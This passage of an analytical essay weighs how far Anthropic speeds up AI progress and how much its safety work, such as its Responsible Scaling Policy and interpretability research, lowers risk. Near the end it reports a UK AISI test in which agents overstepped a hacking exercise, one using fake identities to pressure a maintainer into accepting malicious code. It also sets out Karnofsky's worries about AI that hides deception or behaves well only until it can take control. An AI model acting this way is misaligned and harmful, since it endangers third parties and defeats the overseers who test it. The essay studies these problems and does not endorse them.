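Most later judgements about Anthropic don't include numbers. One critic of its strategy thought that its work on automating AI research shortens timelines "at least a little", though not by much. The same critic thought that Amodei's earlier work at OpenAI and the founding of Anthropic had probably shortened timelines significantly, but that this no longer mattered much. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky predicted that AI progress would slow slightly if everyone who shares his worries stayed away from AI companies. One published model of Anthropic's overall effect estimates a much larger acceleration, of 6 to 18 months.

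| Who estimated | Action and period | Effect on the arrival of powerful AI |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | OpenAI's release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | OpenAI's release of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks |
| Commenter on the *Playbook* | Anthropic's existence, over nine months to mid-2023 | 3–5 months, as a lower bound |
| Critic of Anthropic's strategy | Anthropic's work on automating AI research | "At least a little" |
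| Karnofsky, 2025 | Everyone who shares his worries leaving AI companies | A slight slowdown if they left |
| One model of Anthropic's effect | Anthropic's activity as a whole | 6–18 months |

The rows estimate the effects of different actions, so they can't be averaged, but some of them constrain others. If the whole ChatGPT release sped up AI by one to four weeks, then Anthropic can't have sped it up by three to five months mainly by hastening OpenAI's releases, unless hastening GPT-4 had a far larger effect. Habryka's figure makes a speedup that large more plausible, but Anthropic would still need to have caused most of ChatGPT's effect, and OpenAI had its own reasons to release it.

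Karnofsky and the commenter also disagree about how Anthropic speeds up AI progress. The 80,000 Hours interviewer asked whether other companies would relax a little if Anthropic dropped out. Karnofsky said that AI progress would slow, mostly because fewer people would be working on it. The commenter attributed nearly all of the effect to pressure on OpenAI. Counting Anthropic's staff would therefore let us estimate a good part of m if Karnofsky is right, but almost none of it if the commenter is right.

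Some of the harm may not involve timing. The critic who answered "at least a little" was more worried that Anthropic makes the race worse without making it shorter. A serious competitor tempts others to cut corners on testing, and its stated ambitions may draw in more companies and governments. Dangerous AI might then arrive at the same time but in worse hands or with less preparation. The formula A = m × h leaves out this risk because m is zero when the timing doesn't change.

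### Measuring the speed-up from inside

If AI speeds up AI research, an AI company should be able to see this in its own records, while outsiders mostly have to guess. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reported that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. (Elsewhere it compares against 2021–2025, a different baseline, since output per engineer was flat until 2024 and then began to climb.) Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic in May 2026. Anthropic said the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

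Thomas Kwa (2026), who works at METR, tried to infer from this number how much faster Anthropic's researchers were working overall. He treated research as the product of two ingredients, code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and planning experiments. He combined them with the Cobb-Douglas function, the simplest formula economists use for output that needs more than one input. If AI does nothing for the non-coding work, the formula reduces to:

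U = M^β

U is the researcher uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a researcher's whole job. M is the growth in code, and β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The value of 0.5 is roughly the middle of what people told Kwa they found reasonable, and U depends heavily on β. If coding took 30% of the time, U would be 1.9, and if it took 70%, U would be 4.3.

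Kwa found that, surprisingly, the estimate hardly depends on how well code can substitute for other work. If code is nearly useless without more thinking to go with it, researchers will move much of their time from coding to thinking. To give eight times the code in the remaining hours, AI must have made each hour of coding more than 20 times as productive. If code is a good substitute for other work, researchers will spend most of their time coding, and an hourly speed-up of less than five is enough. Uplift is between about 2.75 and 2.9 in both cases. The estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI helps less with the most important code.

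Kwa settled on an uplift of about 2.5 after considering what might be wrong with the eightfold figure. AI may write longer code to do the same job. In an earlier METR trial, developers using AI wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines, and correcting for that would bring the uplift down to about 2. Researchers may also be producing code they would never have bothered to write by hand, or writing more because it has become fun. Kwa thought these problems were real but unlikely to bring the uplift below 2.

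Others at METR disagreed, and Kwa published a comment by his colleague Nate Rush. Rush found a doubling for a single researcher plausible but thought Kwa had drawn too much from one metric. If AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be, and about half of the rest has very little value, then the real increase in useful code is closer to 2.5 times than eight. Kwa's simplest formula would then give an uplift of about 1.6. Kwa and Rush can therefore arrive at uplift estimates of 2.5 and about 1.6 while using the same data and agreeing on the algebra.

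In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Such impressions can be badly wrong, as in a METR trial where developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%.

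Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026) strongly doubted the survey. It gave a best guess of 1.55x, with low confidence, and suggested that the estimates of well-informed Anthropic employees who had thought carefully about the question were closer to 1.5x than to 4x. The answer depends heavily on how the question is interpreted. Asking employees how much slower last week's work would have gone without AI would exaggerate AI's value to the company, because that work included tasks people chose because AI made them easy. A stricter question is how much faster every employee would have to work, at everything including meetings, to make up for losing AI altogether. The paper also criticized Anthropic for publishing almost nothing about how it ran the survey.

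Even an agreed uplift figure would not be enough to calculate the speed of AI progress, because research also needs chips for experiments. The Redwood author estimates that algorithmic progress grows with labor to the power 0.55 and experimental computing power to the power 0.45. The author also attributes about two-thirds of all AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, which do not get larger when researchers work faster. The results below apply these figures to each of the three uplift estimates, with computing power held constant.

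| Researcher uplift | Algorithmic progress | Overall AI progress | Time for a normal year's progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Redwood author's guess) | 1.3 times as fast | 1.2 times as fast | About 10 months |
| 2.5 (Kwa's central estimate) | 1.7 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast | A little over 8 months |
| 4 (median answer in Anthropic's survey) | 2.1 times as fast | 1.8 times as fast | About 7 months |

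The exponents are also guesses. The Redwood author considers 0.7 or 0.3 somewhat plausible for labor. With those values, the survey's fourfold uplift would make overall progress 2.1 or 1.3 times as fast, respectively.

This matters because Anthropic treats a doubling of the overall pace as a sign of danger. Kwa quotes its April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, a document describing the model's abilities and risks, as putting the acceleration "well short of" a sustained doubling caused by AI. He thinks his estimate is compatible with the card, since he measured the speed of researchers and Anthropic measured the speed of progress. But Anthropic also estimated that a doubling would require an uplift about ten times larger than the one it was seeing. The Redwood author calculated that an uplift of about five would be enough, and believed the figure would be about eight under the timelines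 model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If Anthropic was assuming a current uplift of four, the figure from its own survey, a doubling would have required an uplift of forty. Without Anthropic's method, nobody outside the company could tell how close it was to its threshold, and it has released stronger models since.

All of these figures compare Anthropic's employees using Claude with the same employees using no AI. Estimating m instead requires a comparison with a world without Anthropic, where many of those employees might be working at OpenAI and using its coding tools. If those tools were only a few months behind Claude, they would provide most of the same speed-up, and only the rest would be due to Anthropic. Claude also helps AI researchers outside Anthropic, whose work isn't included in Anthropic's count of merged code.

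## How does safety work become an estimate of risk reduced?

To estimate safety benefit, someone has to describe how a piece of work would prevent a catastrophe and then judge how likely each part of that account is, because there is no release date to start from. Karnofsky gave three such accounts when he told 80,000 Hours in July 2025 why he had joined Anthropic.

### Karnofsky's three routes

The route he finds most exciting is making safety measures cheap enough for rivals to copy. A company takes an idea for reducing risk, discovers the many ways it breaks in practice, and improves it until a competitor could adopt it without falling behind. He compared this to solar power, where spending on early research eventually produced a technology that could compete on its own merits. One of his examples is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that make it much harder to jailbreak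 a model (trick it into giving help it should refuse). Getting the filters to work took considerable effort, and he said making them cheap and practical takes even more.

Competition to be responsible works mainly through hiring. If talented people prefer to work for a company with a good safety record, its rivals have to improve theirs, and they may invent measures the first company never thought of. The evidence for this is thin. Karnofsky's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, had made an update that caused its model to identify as Hitler. The press covered it, but xAI was still hiring, and Wiblin didn't know whether anyone had resigned over it. Karnofsky replied that even xAI had a safety policy and took some measures to stop its models from behaving badly.

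Informing the world doesn't require rivals to copy anything. A company with popular models can study how people use them and how the models behave, then publish what it learns. Anthropic's Clio system, for example, reports trends in how people use Claude while protecting individual customers' privacy. But this information lowers risk only if it leads somebody to act differently. Karnofsky said that he constantly tells people how terrifying he finds the situation, and that it doesn't seem to have much effect.

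### What has to be true

Suppose a company develops a method for making AI safer and hopes that others will copy it. The method reduces catastrophic risk only if all of these are true:

- The danger it addresses is real.
- It works on today's models.
- It will still work on models powerful enough to be dangerous.
- The companies that matter use it.
- Nothing as good would have appeared in time anyway.

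In the formula for B, the size of the danger sets r, and the other conditions supply the probabilities that multiply it.

There is already some evidence about whether the danger is real. In 2025 Karnofsky said that researchers had caught AI systems doing "really sketchy stuff" in fairly realistic tests, and that models often cheated on coding tasks, but that he saw few signs of models trying to gain power or money for themselves. Nobody can observe how likely a much more capable model is to try. Good behavior doesn't settle the question either, because we would see it whether the danger was absent or the model was hiding it well. Karnofsky thinks that the best strategy for an AI that wanted power might be to do nothing wrong at all until people had put it in charge of almost everything.

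The easiest condition to check is **whether a method works on today's models**. Researchers can train a model to misbehave, apply the method and see whether the model behaves better. But a model that seems to have stopped cheating may only have become better at avoiding detection. Karnofsky thinks current models are unreliable enough for researchers to estimate some limits on how far this has happened.

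Developers can't test a safety technique on dangerous models before those models exist. Until then, the only evidence is results on weaker systems and arguments about how more capable ones will differ. A monitor that catches clumsy deception may miss skilled deception, and the failure would appear only once the consequences were serious.

**Adoption** leaves more records, because companies publish safety policies and describe their methods in papers. But a promise to use a method is weaker evidence than its use. Karnofsky's former employer, Open Philanthropy, funded campaigners who persuaded food companies to promise to use only cage-free eggs. He estimated that the companies had kept about half of those promises, or maybe more.

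How many companies need to adopt a safety method also depends on the threat. Karnofsky imagined ten companies with equally capable models. If three of them make their models impossible to steal, a hostile government will steal from one of the other seven, so the world is hardly safer. But if saboteurs have secretly corrupted seven of the models, having three that people can trust is very valuable.

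Wiblin mainly worried that the most reckless leading company would determine the outcome, whatever the others did. Karnofsky largely agreed that this would happen if Anthropic were the only company to take precautions. But if companies taking reasonable precautions held most of the industry's resources, he expected their AI systems to contain the rest, much as police contain criminals despite having to follow more rules. Both saw biological weapons as a possible exception, since an attacker can look for whichever model has the weakest safeguards.

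Safety work is replaceable if something as good would have appeared anyway. When several groups research the same idea at the same time, one of them could probably have dropped out without much loss. Work is also more replaceable when companies have a commercial reason to do it. A company will try to stop its chatbot from making racist remarks whether or not it worries about catastrophe, because it wants to sell the chatbot. Companies have less reason to pay for research that becomes useful only with far more powerful systems, because it has no customers today and anyone can use the results once they are published.

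Safety benefit is hard to estimate partly because the work that other companies were least likely to do is often the hardest to test. Work that solves a visible problem in current products has the best evidence that it works, but other companies also had the strongest reason to do it. In the dispute over reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, Karnofsky noted that some people take its spread through the industry as proof that it was always a commercial innovation.

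A chain of probabilities also leaves out the possibility that safety work makes things worse. Suppose a company would refuse to release a model with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe but would accept a 2% chance. Safety research that cuts the chance to 2% leads the company to release the model, so the risk from that model rises from zero to 2%. Karnofsky gave other examples, such as alignment research giving people false confidence, or drawing them towards an approach that fails and away from one that would have worked. He thought the odds of any AI safety project doing good were only slightly better than even, judged by its effects over billions of years. Wiblin, thinking about the next 20 to 50 years, put the odds for alignment and security work at about 60 to 40.

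### A technique: reading a model's internal workings

Interpretability researchers try to find out what happens inside an AI model, whose behavior comes from calculations with huge quantities of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. If they could read those calculations, they might catch a model planning to deceive them even though its answers looked fine.

One obstacle is superposition. A model represents more concepts than it has artificial neurons, so a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that tries to separate them. It learns a large dictionary of patterns, called features, and rewrites the model's activity at each moment as a combination of a few of them:

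x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Here x is the list of numbers describing the model's activity, each d is a feature in the dictionary, and each a measures how strongly that feature is present. Training discourages the network from using many features at once, so nearly all of the a's are zero. A person can often work out what a feature stands for by looking at the text that activates it.

In September 2023, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues used this method in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They hoped it would be a step towards "enumerative safety", which means listing all of a model's features and thereby guaranteeing that it won't do something dangerous, such as deceive people. On 4 October, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, in which they extracted a large number of understandable features from a one-layer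 transformer, a tiny language model.

The method clearly worked on small models in 2023. Since then, researchers have used sparse autoencoders in a test where teams had to discover a goal that colleagues had planted in a model. It is much less certain that the method will work on a dangerous model. The kind of guarantee Cunningham's team described also requires a complete list of features. A partial list could still reveal a particular problem, but it might omit the feature that matters. In 2025, Karnofsky thought interpretability might give some signs that a model was thinking about deception, but that really convincing evidence was unlikely if the model never misbehaved.

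Adoption is also hard to judge. Rivals can read the published papers and have written many of their own, but interpretability lowers risk only if a company changes a model, or decides not to release it, because of what researchers find inside. One alignment researcher suggested asking which existing techniques the leading companies would use if a sudden, large increase in computing power made models dangerous tomorrow. The researcher expected them to rely on training from human feedback, and saw a modest chance that interpretability would detect a serious problem in time for people to change course.

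Anthropic's 2023 paper looks highly replaceable, since Cunningham's team, working outside the company, published the same basic technique a few weeks earlier. The team used far less computing power than training a language model takes, and it worked on small models that anyone can download. This is some evidence against the Anthropic founders' claim that researchers need models developed in-house to study how models work, although only the owner of a closed frontier model, or someone the owner gives access, can study its internals.

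The outside team built on earlier work by one of its members, Lee Sharkey. He, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge had posted *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* on an online forum in 2022, according to the references in *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026). *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, by Cunningham's team, also traces the mathematics to Olshausen and Field in 1997 and notes that Yun and colleagues applied a similar method to a language model in 2021. But the team took the idea of enumerative safety from a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic. Without that paper, outsiders might have started later or worked on something else. Anthropic may therefore deserve only a few weeks' credit for the sparse autoencoder and considerably more for the earlier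 work that made people want one. There is no rival paper of similar date from which to estimate how much more.

The answer changes again if we ask about everyone who worries about catastrophic risk, rather than just Anthropic. Cunningham's team also worried about deceptive AI, so without safety-minded researchers, both 2023 papers might never have been written. One sceptic argued in an online discussion that interpretability would have developed anyway, because companies that sell AI know that customers don't want a black box. A defender of the safety movement replied by comparing citations of companies' recent interpretability papers. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had the most, followed by OpenAI, with other companies far behind. The defender linked this order to how seriously each company took safety.

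If customer demand were the main cause, OpenAI should have at least as much reason to do this research as Anthropic. But the comparison came from a quick search, and Anthropic often publishes papers on its own website, which distorts its citation counts. The ranking also doesn't show that concern about catastrophe caused the research. Chris Olah, who did more than anyone to found the field, was working on it before he co-founded Anthropic, and a company that hires a field's leading researchers will produce many of its most cited papers.

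### A practice: the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 19 September 2023, sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous. If a model could help people make biological weapons, for instance, Anthropic must make it harder to misuse and steal. Rivals can copy measures like these, so the policy is a good test of whether one company's safety work reduces risk when other companies copy it.

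METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) predicted that widespread adoption of high-quality policies would significantly reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe compared with business as usual, although METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (October 2023), Christiano guessed that a very good policy, effectively implemented, could cut risk perhaps tenfold. He mainly doubted whether developers would adopt good policies and carry them out. A commenter called the tenfold figure "wild", arguing that much of the variation in possible outcomes comes from how difficult the underlying problem is.

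Christiano's tenfold figure was for a very good policy, and Anthropic's was not yet one. In the same post, he said that preliminary policies like Anthropic's already reduced risk meaningfully, because they made protective measures more urgent and a pause more likely if those measures weren't ready. A careful person could have given Anthropic this kind of credit in 2023.

In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a third version of the policy with its own account of what the earlier versions had achieved. The table compares the hopes behind the policy with what had happened by then.

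| Hope in 2023 | Position in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic will build safeguards sooner because its own policy requires them | It developed better filters for dangerous content and activated stricter protections against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025 |
| Other companies will adopt similar policies | Eleven had done so |
| The policies will influence laws | California, New York and the EU were starting to require frameworks for managing catastrophic risk |
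| Reaching a danger threshold will persuade companies and governments to act together | This mostly didn't happen, partly because tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold |
| Anthropic will pause if its safeguards aren't ready | Anthropic dropped the pledge |

The count of eleven comes from *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund for the AI governance research group GovAI.

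The best evidence of an effect concerns Anthropic. Karnofsky recalled that right after the company adopted the policy, its security team said it needed more staff to comply, and got them. He also found it hard to imagine a busy AI company taking every step needed to guard against biological weapons unless a policy required it.

It is harder to say how much of the adoption by rivals was due to Anthropic. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind both adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its first policy. But the idea came partly from outside the company. Karnofsky, who was not yet at Anthropic, had developed it in 2023 with Christiano and METR, which had been consulting with several parties. The British government was also asking companies to publish their safety policies for its AI Safety Summit that November, and "Responsible Capability Scaling" was one of the nine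 areas on its list, according to *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies*. Rivals might therefore have published something similar within months even if Anthropic had not. Anthropic's contribution was to go first and give others a text to work from, and Williams and Freund say that many companies modeled their frameworks on it.

Anthropic's pledge to pause training shows how an estimate can count a benefit that never occurs. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's original policy, which said that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if scaling outpaced its safety procedures. By 2026 the company had concluded that if it alone paused, less careful rivals would take the lead. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported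 that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic kept its existing protections and reclassified some of the more demanding measures as recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals.

Observers disagreed about how much credit the pledge deserved in 2023. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3 A Matter of Trust* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, as saying after the change that he had never believed in the policy. A reader there asked where he had said so beforehand. Williams and Freund had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. Karnofsky defended the new version in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might do so if competitors didn't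 make similar commitments. Some comments on his defense disputed whether earlier descriptions of such commitments had made this clear. One description promised to delay development "if needed" without saying that the promise depended on what rivals did.

The policy's wording partly supports both sides. Williams and Freund found that the 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version widened this to cover any rival about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. A reader in 2023 would have had good reason to think the pledge was nearly unconditional, but would have been wrong to treat a company's statement about its future behavior as a guarantee.

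The policy's influence on rivals could also become harmful. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the new version as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding the reports and goals that Anthropic introduced in exchange. On the other hand, dropping the old pledge might lead to more honest reports about risk. Under the pledge, reaching a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached it. Any estimate of the policy's benefit also needs regular updating, since Anthropic issued three more versions in the three months after the February one.

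### Why an averted catastrophe leaves no record

The policy effects we can document are staff, filters, published frameworks and laws. To estimate how much these reduce risk, we would need to know how likely a catastrophe would have been without them.

Estimating how much risk a model's safeguards remove requires knowing how dangerous the model is without them, which is hard even for the company that built it. Anthropic's models, for example, pass most of the quick tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing doesn't show that the risk is high, because a person who gets good answers may still fail in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. By the time such trials end, more powerful models are available.

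Years without a disaster are weak evidence that safeguards work. Suppose that safeguards halve the chance of a catastrophe, from 2% a year to 1%. The chance of getting through five years safely would be about 95% with the safeguards and 90% without them. Someone who started out 50% confident that the safeguards worked would be only about 51% confident after five safe years. Researchers could compare how often a common harm happened before and after the safeguards, but a catastrophe that has never happened has a recorded rate of zero in both periods.

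For risks from misaligned AI, much of the benefit is still in the future. Karnofsky said in 2025 that nobody could see large effects of safety work on misalignment risk, because misalignment wasn't yet very dangerous. He thought the same kinds of work would matter far more once AI could automate research. An estimate made today is therefore largely a forecast of how companies will use that work later.

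Claims about averted risk also can't be checked against an observed total, whereas Habryka and Christiano could check ChatGPT's supposed share against total investment in AI. The only limit on total averted risk is the starting risk, which is one of the things people disagree about most. Suppose that ten organizations each claim to have lowered catastrophic risk by 3 percentage points, for a total of 30. Someone who thinks the risk was 50% to begin with could accept all ten claims, while someone who thinks it was 5% would have to reject most of them.

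## What evidence could make the safety estimate firmer?

Estimating safety benefit would be easier if researchers could test AI the way engineers test cars. Karnofsky makes this comparison in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, an essay he wrote before joining Anthropic. Engineers crash cars on purpose, and drivers try new models on quiet roads. The results predict fairly well what will happen in traffic, and a defect the tests miss usually causes a handful of accidents and a recall. Karnofsky gives four reasons why a good result in an AI safety test is less reassuring.

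### Karnofsky's four problems

The Lance Armstrong problem is that good behavior and well-hidden bad behavior look alike. Armstrong won the Tour de France seven times in a row and seemed unusually clean, and investigators concluded only years after his last win that he had been doping. Karnofsky imagines AI systems that write software meant to speed up a website, but the software only falsifies the loading times. After the developers change the training, such incidents become rarer. The systems may have become more honest, better at deceiving people, or better at judging when someone would catch them.

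The King Lear problem is that an AI system may behave well while people can still shut it down, and differently once it has a chance to take control. Lear's two elder daughters flatter him until he has handed over his kingdom, then show their contempt. On his blog, Cold Takes, Karnofsky also gives the example of Volkswagen, which programmed engines to turn on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, they emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. He guesses that regulators caught the company by testing cars on real roads and working out how the cheating device operated. Researchers can't safely test an AI system by giving it a real chance to disempower humanity, and they may not understand its inner workings well enough to find a similar cheating mechanism.

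Karnofsky's third worry was that AI systems were then too weak to show the behavior that matters most, such as deceiving their supervisors. He compared studying them to studying human medicine using only lab mice. He expected this problem to be temporary, but feared that once suitable systems existed, companies would deploy them too fast for research to keep up.

The first contact problem concerns AI systems far more capable than people, and he compared preparing for it to preparing to meet extraterrestrials. Such systems might cooperate so well that no AI system could be trusted to supervise another, or they might rearrange their own internals to mislead anyone inspecting them. Methods that had worked until then could fail without any visible sign.

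A safety estimate depends on a chain of steps. The easiest step to check is whether a method works on today's models, and the Lance Armstrong problem weakens the evidence for it. The other three problems make it hard to know whether the method will still work on dangerous models.

### Safety benchmarks

Benchmarks are the easiest substitute for a real test of safety. A company can run one as soon as it has changed a model, and anyone can compare the scores. But a score may rise only because the model has become more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happens.

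The researchers took 26 chat models and 12 ordinary tests of ability, in subjects such as mathematics and medicine. They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the models differ most, to reduce each model's 12 results to one capability score. This score captured about 71% of the variation between the models. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed using a Spearman correlation, which is 100% if the rankings are identical, zero if they are unrelated, and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. The ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and the researchers treated anything below 40% as low.

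| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Its decisions vary little with a person's age, race or gender | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | It resists tricks that people have written to get forbidden help | −31.4% |
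| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| Weapons knowledge, biology | It lacks knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked capability. If models become more truthful simply because they are larger, every company that trains a larger model will get the same improvement, and the one that did truthfulness research deserves little extra credit. Ren and colleagues therefore advise safety researchers to work on problems that larger models won't solve. A strong negative correlation between capability and safety scores makes a benchmark more useful for showing that a company's safety work had an effect. More capable models tended to repeat users' opinions more, so a company whose new model is much more capable but no more likely to do this has probably done something to prevent it.

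How a score is calculated can matter as much as what it is meant to measure. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy in language models. When the part of the score that rewards accuracy was removed, the correlation fell to 20.1%. A company could therefore report much better "calibration" just by making its model more accurate.

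The study covered only 26 models, so a measured correlation of 40% is consistent with a true value anywhere from about zero to nearly 70%. Both of its alignment benchmarks measure whether people or AI judges like a chatbot's answers, and few people who worry about AI taking over would accept that as a test of alignment. Comparing different models also can't show whether a technique made a particular model safer. For that, researchers measure one model before and after applying the technique. Ren and colleagues see the point of requiring this but say that researchers tend to drop such requirements in later work. They also warn that a low correlation with capability shows only that a benchmark measures something else, which may have nothing to do with catastrophe.

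Even a perfect benchmark would not measure B, because a benchmark gives a score and B is a change in probability. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, call capabilities "only indicators of risk, not measures of risk". In a pilot study, they asked experts to turn results from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, into probabilities. In their illustration, an expert learns that a model can solve a certain task, and raises their estimate of the chance that an attacker succeeds in creating malware by 5%. The 5% is the expert's judgement about what the measured result implies.

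### Forecasts with and without safeguards

Forecasters can estimate the risk with a safeguard and without it, and the difference is in the same unit as B. The best example is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, from July 2025. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with strong records of accurate prediction, how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert gave these answers:

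| Assumption | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at solving problems with experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards in place | 0.4% |

The safeguards cut the risk by 0.85 percentage points a year, almost nine-tenths of what AI had added. But AI companies would carry out only some of them, by keeping their models closed and making them hard to jailbreak. The other safeguard was a legal requirement for companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. The 0.4% figure reflects all the safeguards together, so it doesn't show how much the AI companies contributed.

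No single AI company could claim all of that contribution, because the forecast assumes that all frontier models are closed and protected. Open models were only about four months behind closed ones in early 2026, so one company's filters may protect the world only until someone else offers a model with the same ability and no filters.

Subtracting one median from another can also be misleading, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the next. The typical expert therefore did not necessarily expect a reduction of 0.85 points.

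Later evidence showed that such forecasts can be wrong in either direction. Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030, but the institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Another panel overestimated how much AI helps people in practice. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the result of a trial by the nonprofit Active Site. The trial randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory for eight weeks with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

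Even this unusually good experiment hardly changed the forecasters' estimates of the risk of a major outbreak. Before they saw the results, the middle half of their forecasts for 2028 ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Of the 65 who answered again afterwards, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 kept it and nine raised it. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The range also narrowed, but that may be partly because they had seen one another's forecasts as well as the results. If a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the median forecaster would put the risk at 0.7%, about double the initial 0.3%. Such conditional forecasts give a rough way to convert laboratory results into risk estimates, and forecasters could refine it by repeating the exercise as new trials finish.

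Forecasts become less certain the further they go beyond existing AI models. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), experts estimated the risk of ransomware attacks on smaller businesses at several levels of AI ability. Their estimates gave more weight to extreme outcomes at higher levels, but those of language models standing in for the experts did not. Replacing human forecasters with AI could therefore make a safety estimate look firmer without adding any knowledge.

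### Counting incidents

Unlike forecasts, incident reports describe events that have already happened. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise on simulated networks 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organizations online. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, counted 19 such actions. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project, using fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

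Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI did not adjust this headline count for the number of runs, but it published the totals. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also gives the number of Mythos 5 runs that went wrong, so the rates are easy to work out.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
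|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had similar numbers of runs, so adjusting for runs changes little. If the models were equally prone to this behavior and every run were independent, a split as uneven as nine to one would occur only about 2% of the time. But the runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used. AISI also traced most of the actions to one agent's sustained effort.

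The unusual conditions also limit what we can conclude from the rates. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the companies' filters against hacking. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it had to go beyond the task's scope to solve it. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behavior is in other settings.

Comparing companies by the incidents they announce is even harder, because nobody knows how many runs produced them. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google and Moonshot as companies that had disclosed undesired behavior by their agents in recent months. A company that tests more, looks harder and publishes more will have a longer list than a careless one. The Belfer Center, a research center at Harvard, notes that the United States has no comprehensive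 federal system that requires incident reports or outside audits, so we can infer little from the absence of a report.

The July incident gives reasons both to raise and to lower an estimate of Anthropic's safety benefit. AISI said it had never seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. This is evidence that the danger is real, which raises r for any method that would prevent it. The incident also eases the lab mice problem, because researchers now have some of the behavior they wanted to study. But Anthropic's training had failed to prevent that behavior, which is a reason to lower the probability that its methods work.

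### When an outsider checks the company's account

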